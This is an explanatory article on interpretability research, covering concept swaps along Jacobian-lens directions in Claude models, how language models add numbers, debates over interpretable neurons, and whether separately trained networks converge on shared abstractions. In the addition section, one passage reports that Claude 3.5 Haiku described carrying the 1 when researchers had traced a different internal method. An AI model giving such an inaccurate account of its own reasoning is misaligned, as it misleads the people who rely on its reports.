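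The researchers then swapped one concept for another. If a model's activity has strength 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along the "ant" direction, the edit swaps these values and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with a known intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to represent the animal before it works out the number of legs. This counts against the possible objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer, 8.

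The new method also supported the earlier findings about planning and language. The model was going to end a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with "the coming fight". Swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the plan had influenced the word before the rhyme too. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long).

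The researchers describe this as the model in some sense thinking in English. But the J-lens can describe a direction only in terms of tokens, so a concept of size that belonged to no language might also appear as "big". On either reading, the Chinese answer depends on a representation that isn't specific to Chinese.

An abstraction should also be useful for more than one purpose. The researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed correctly. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Separate memorised answers about France could not easily explain the successes, but the failures show that the method does not capture every concept the model uses. Most failures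 occurred when the original concept was only weakly active along its J-lens direction.

In another experiment, the researchers fed Claude a blend of the representations of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activity changed gradually too. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so it provides some independent evidence that different inputs lead to a shared internal category.

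### Information that is present but unused

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude eight short passages and replaced the J-space representation of each passage's language with that of another language. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the text as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although the lens detected "Spanish" in both tasks.

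When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed length, it usually broke the lines in the right place, so it must have had some representation of their length. But the lens showed no numbers, and changing counts in the forties to the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65.

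How much activity a representation accounts for is also a poor guide to its importance. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the researchers constructed representations of that concept without using the J-lens. Only about 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the relevant part of the J-space.

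The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the strongest version of this edit, accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests was nearly unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because the text held the intermediate results.

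Engineers had not built a separate component for this purpose into the models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who study consciousness, compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that they think makes information widely available in the brain. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious about the comparison, because a transformer lacks the recurrent connections that the brain's workspace depends on. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful because most of the evidence comes from Claude.

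It is still hard to say what produced this organisation. The J-space exists in models trained only to predict text, but further training as an assistant changes its contents. After that training, signs of empathy or concern about safety appear while the model is still reading a user's message. Next-token prediction on varied text therefore doesn't explain everything researchers find in a fully trained assistant.

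In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Michael Lepori and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the representations they form from a prompt. Earlier work had shown that a model's activity can reorganise to match a pattern that appears only in the prompt. For example, if "apple" often follows "bird" in a walk around an invented grid, the model's representations of the two words can move closer together. Lepori and colleagues found that open-weight models often struggled to use such structure to predict the next word or solve simple tasks, even when their activity contained it. The strongest reasoning models they tested did not solve the tasks reliably either.

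Many training examples connect the concept of France to questions about capitals and languages, but none cover an arrangement invented in the current prompt. A model may therefore have an accurate internal representation without having learned a general way to use it.

### Two accounts of addition

The same models seem to use two different methods for addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to arithmetic in Llama 3 and other models. Each neuron responded to a narrow pattern, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a particular last digit, and raised the probability of answers that fit it. Disabling the neurons relevant to a problem reduced accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models combine many such heuristics instead of following one general procedure.

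Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks size with several circles similar to those in the small networks trained on modular addition. By intervening on the models, they showed that the models use this helix when they add.

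The sum 36 + 59 can be computed by adding angles. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and corresponds to a last digit of 5. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, which corresponds to 95.

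As in modular addition, the two circles together distinguish numbers better than either does alone. The larger circle barely separates 95 from 94. The smaller one separates them clearly but doesn't separate 95 from 85, because both end in 5.

The heuristic account can describe the same calculation. Imagine a neuron that computes

max(0, cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9),

where s is the sum. Its output is 0.1 if the sum ends in 5 and zero otherwise, so a researcher would label it "sum ends in 5". A similar neuron on the larger circle,

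max(0, cos(3.6° × (s − 95)) − 0.9),

would respond to sums from 88 to 102. Only one number in that range ends in 5. The two neurons look like separate rules, but both read positions on circles.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the same sum and found a similar division of labour. One path estimated the size of the answer, and another determined its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, rather than the method they had found inside it.

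So the two accounts mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels, but they differ on how general it is. A rule that applies only when the first number is in the thirties doesn't fit a method that treats every number alike, and a model with many such rules might fail on combinations they cover badly. Neither account explains how a model would handle sums much longer than the ones the researchers tested. The evidence against simple memorisation is stronger than the evidence for a complete procedure for addition.

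Pretraining on ordinary text can apparently teach a model something about numbers that training on addition alone does not. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that a pretrained model used low-frequency patterns in its number representations to estimate the size of a sum, and high-frequency patterns for properties such as whether the sum was odd or even. A model trained only on addition, from random weights, used just the low-frequency patterns and was less accurate. Giving a new model the pretrained representations of number tokens restored the accuracy.

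When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the J-lens readout one after another. Further interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on these stages at the depths where they appeared. The model therefore carried intermediate results from one operation to the next, whatever method it used for each.

Swapping small number words was less successful. The researchers suggest that the model may add these numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number words. The second explanation fits the helix well, since the representation of a number as a position on several circles may differ from the direction that makes the model say the number's name.

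### From features to neurons

Anthropic's 2025 tracing relied on features that a second network extracted, and such networks can make activity look more meaningful than it is. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

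A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that responds to a particular word even in a random transformer that has learned nothing, because the transformer's activity still depends on which words are in the real text it receives. A feature with a sensible label is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned an abstraction. The swap from Texas to California is much better evidence, because there is no reason to expect a random network to turn it into a swap from Austin to Sacramento.

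Another response is to study the original neurons without a second network. Many researchers had given up on this because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition appeared to explain why. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and contributed to some of the original studies.

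One famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. The network's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret, but Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of its neurons easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

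Cammarata also describes neurons that come to respond to a wider range of text during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron responded to several unrelated things, although each response developed from the previous one.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single job.

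Even if these estimates are right, they don't rule out superposition. A neuron can have one clear function while the signal it sends overlaps with signals from other neurons. Beckmann and colleagues measured this kind of overlap among the directions for intersections in their taxi network, and it helped explain the network's wrong turns. The essay is a stronger challenge to the idea that neurons group concepts arbitrarily than to the idea that concepts interfere with each other.

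Critics of the essay raise other doubts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. His team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

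Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%. A label such as "sum ends in 5" describes when a neuron is active. Explaining how a model answers a question also requires knowing how thousands of neurons combine, why training produced that combination, and when it will fail. A person could therefore label nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain why the model fails. Neither number comes from a standard measure of understanding, so the difference between them mainly reflects how much each researcher wants an explanation to cover.

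Potts's criticism was fair for the essay's early audits, but more systematic work followed in November. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's technical paper on neurons, which reports that most neurons have a single combination of context and function, and that automatically written explanations can predict their activity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models' behaviour. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

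Goodfire's paper also found that a model did not need most of its neurons to process any one token. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected subnetworks, about 8%, increased the loss by just 2.9%. If so few neurons matter for each token, tracing how they produce a prediction might be manageable.

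inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. The researchers kept only as many neurons as each model needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
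| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number of neurons grew 36-fold. The model that Goodfire had tested also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai included an always-active subnetwork, keeping about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 8%.

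In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same subnetwork. Grouping the tokens with a standard statistical method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. Some of the apparent order may therefore come from how researchers choose the examples, even when they look at the original neurons.

These results suggest that fully explaining a large model's prediction would be difficult, whether or not each neuron is easy to label. Even if 90% of 286,000 neurons had one clear function, the other 28,600 would not, and all of them could affect the same token. Counting neurons cannot test the 90% estimate, so the group plans to label them in a separate study.

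## Do independently trained networks arrive at the same abstractions?

If networks learn their abstractions from data, networks with different designs should form similar abstractions when trained on similar data. Comparisons of many trained networks support this for broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, but much less for finer distinctions.

### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't simply compare two networks unit by unit, because the third unit in one has no particular connection with the third unit in the other. Instead, they compare which inputs each network treats as similar. If a network turns an input xᵢ into a list of numbers f(xᵢ), the similarity of two inputs is

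K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For lists scaled to length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating all of a network's activity changes every list but none of the similarities.

Suppose two networks represent five pictures as directions in a plane:

| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
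| Network A | 0° | 30° | 50° | 120° | 140° |
| Network B | 200° | 215° | 250° | 320° | 345° |

The angles are completely different, but in both networks the dog's two nearest neighbours are the cat and the wolf, and the car and truck are closest to each other. Only the dog's nearest neighbour differs between the networks. It is the wolf in A and the cat in B, so four of the five nearest neighbours match, giving a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.8. If we count the two nearest neighbours of each picture, the score rises to 1 because the order of the cat and the wolf no longer matters. Counting more neighbours therefore makes the test coarser.

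### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

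Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more the items it represented as similar overlapped with those the vision models represented as similar. But the highest overlap score was only 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap and unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

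They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias narrows the choice further. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one description. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. After ideal training, such a network's similarities are, apart from a constant,

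K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so they coincide five times as often as they would by chance. That ratio is the same for pictures and descriptions, so both kinds of network should end up with the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also covers only which things occur together, so it supports shared abstractions more than shared submodels, which would also have to represent how one state leads to the next.

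### How much agreement survives stricter tests

Some measures of similarity between networks give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. With many dimensions and few examples, unrelated representations can appear similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

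Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures 200 times and repeating the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at τ, the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). If τ is 0.30, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

This correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures that compare all similarities at once. With one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that different networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but that the distances between items are not becoming more alike.

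*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the nearest neighbours match only roughly across networks. The original test used 1,024 pictures, so each picture's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, two networks may both match a car to the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model may match it to a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car.

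When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between vision and language models, based on ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models remained stable when it was based on the nearest 1% of the collection instead of ten neighbours. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

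More detailed captions improved agreement only up to between 100 and 250 words per picture, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. The original trend also did not continue in recent language models, whose agreement with vision models no longer rose with their ability on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), however, reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Both findings may be right, since networks can share some fine distinctions while disagreeing about most of them.

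### Moving a concept from one network to another

Networks with similar patterns of activity may still use them to affect their outputs differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested these effects with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers used to find the direction in a model's activity that promotes each word. The study looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others reproduced the effects of the receiving language model's own directions 92% as well as the best linear map did.

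The method also worked between text and pictures. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text. They rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activity for one half of an image of two dogs. The model's output described an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across all such tests, the receiving model's output named the new object in the chosen half 92% of the time.

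That model had learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, directions from each network had some effect in the other, but only 20% to 23% as much as the receiving network's own directions. About two thirds of the effect on the classifiers also raised the scores of closely related classes, so the edits mostly shifted the classifiers toward a general kind of thing. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement is coarse. The classifiers had also learned from 1,000 labels that people chose, so their training included human categories even without sentences.

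### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (May 2026) examined what vision models have in common. They showed 22,248 pictures of everyday objects to 162 networks and used 50 dimensions to summarise how similar each network's representations of the pictures were to one another. Each dimension gives every picture a value of zero or more. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. Multiplying two pictures' values on each dimension and adding the products approximates their similarity.

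A dimension is universal if other networks have one with nearly the same values for the same pictures. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of networks and scored each match by the squared cosine between the two lists of values. If the values for three pictures are 3, 2 and 0 in one network and 2, 3 and 0 in the other, the cosine is 12/13 and the score is about 0.85. They then averaged each dimension's scores over all the other networks and corrected for chance.

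The most universal dimension scored 0.54, about 64% of what one could realistically expect, since repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed at only 0.84. People who looked at the pictures with the highest values on a dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind.

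The researchers then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect:

| What varied | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained to classify the same images | No significant effect |
| Number of weights | All 162 | Correlation of only 0.08 |
| Size of the labelled dataset | 12, trained on about 1,000 or 21,000 categories | No significant effect |
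| Choice of web data | 7 of the same design | Less variation than among 7 random networks |
| Training task | 23 of the same design, trained on the same images | Highest for recognising objects and scenes |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single inductive bias accounts for universality, which supports the view that abstractions don't depend on one architecture. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the shared dimensions must come from training.

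But the result also complicates the claim that data supply the abstractions, because changing the dataset made little difference. This is probably because the datasets contain much the same things, photographs of what people find worth photographing. Narrower data did matter in a small comparison, where a network trained only on faces scored 0.056 and networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. The training task also had an effect, which shows that networks trained on similar pictures can learn different dimensions when their tasks differ.

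The comparisons can't rule out an effect of architecture either. Architecture explains an estimated 7% of the variation in universality, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 29%. None of the 162 was a plain network, and even the most general designs cut images into patches. Two designs could also have equally universal dimensions on average without sharing the same dimensions. Dimensions specific to one network contributed as much as universal ones to the similarities it represented between images, so a large part of each network's organisation isn't shared with the others.

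### Other reasons for agreement

Networks may also agree because their designers make similar choices. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that common patterns became more frequent as the field "converged on best practices". Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that run well on available hardware. Some agreement may not depend on what most of the network has learned. Murphy and Brostow found a CKA of 0.78 for the directions that promote words in their language models. It was still 0.57 after they replaced all the trained layers with random ones and kept only the final table that converts activity into words.

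Networks can also share errors. If many of them recognise water birds by the water behind them, they will agree closely about which pictures are alike, and comparing them with each other can't reveal the mistake. It is more informative to compare them with something that learned differently, and Mahner and colleagues compared them with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the monkeys' neural activity better, with a correlation of 0.74. The monkeys hadn't learned from labelled photographs, so labels and datasets probably don't explain all of the agreement.

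### One picture, two kinds of network

Two networks can behave identically and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one feature also changes others that should be independent.

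Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the networks behind the visitors' favourites became the parents of the next generation, whose weights and connections were randomly changed. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular result, and they could continue from pictures that others had bred. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

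Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performed exactly the same calculation. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the colour of every point. Its skull looks the same as the original. Because the networks' only inputs are positions, the researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture and see how each network built up its skull.

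In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns that looked little like a skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

Changing one weight at a time made the difference clearer. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In a similar network that drew an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing single weights distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry.

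Two formulas show why. Let x be the position relative to the centre, negative on the left and positive on the right. When w, a and b are all 1, w|x| and a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) give the same symmetric pattern. Changing w to 1.5 changes both sides equally, but changing a to 1.5 changes only the right side. The symmetry is built into the first formula, but in the second it depends on a and b being equal.

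Kumar and colleagues looked for the same clean features in combinations of the trained network's units and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained. It also persisted in networks that used only ReLU.

### From one skull to a large model

It is unclear how far this result extends to large models. The trained network saw only one picture, so it had no examples showing that a skull's mouth can open or its eyes can close. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they leave that experiment to others. The choice of target also favoured the evolved network, because the skull was one of the pictures people had kept from a system biased toward symmetry.

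The comparison also does not isolate gradient descent as the cause, because the evolved networks started small and grew, and human visitors guided them. In an earlier study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, the same evolutionary method produced much more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target picture. This suggests that pursuing a single target matters more than how the weights are changed.

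For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on cases where a model succeeds at one task but fails at a similar one. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but failed with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures are consistent with separate mechanisms for the same concept, but a single mechanism that sometimes receives poor input could also cause them, as the taxi network's wrong turns showed. GPT-4's success doesn't prove that its mechanism is unified, since the trained network also drew a perfect skull without a unified mechanism.

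Later work suggests the disorder is avoidable. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), which uses the Picbreeder skull, butterfly and apple for comparison, reports that clean, reusable parts emerge only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Architecture may therefore affect how well a network organises its abstractions even when it doesn't affect what the network can do.

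The training objective matters too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity. The first network then had to do its task while keeping its activity easy to compress. This led gradient descent to produce much more regular internal patterns for the Picbreeder butterfly. On division modulo 97, a transformer needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as it did with weight decay alone, not counting the work of training the second network. The added bias towards regularity is generic, but the picture networks had not developed that regularity from matching the data perfectly.
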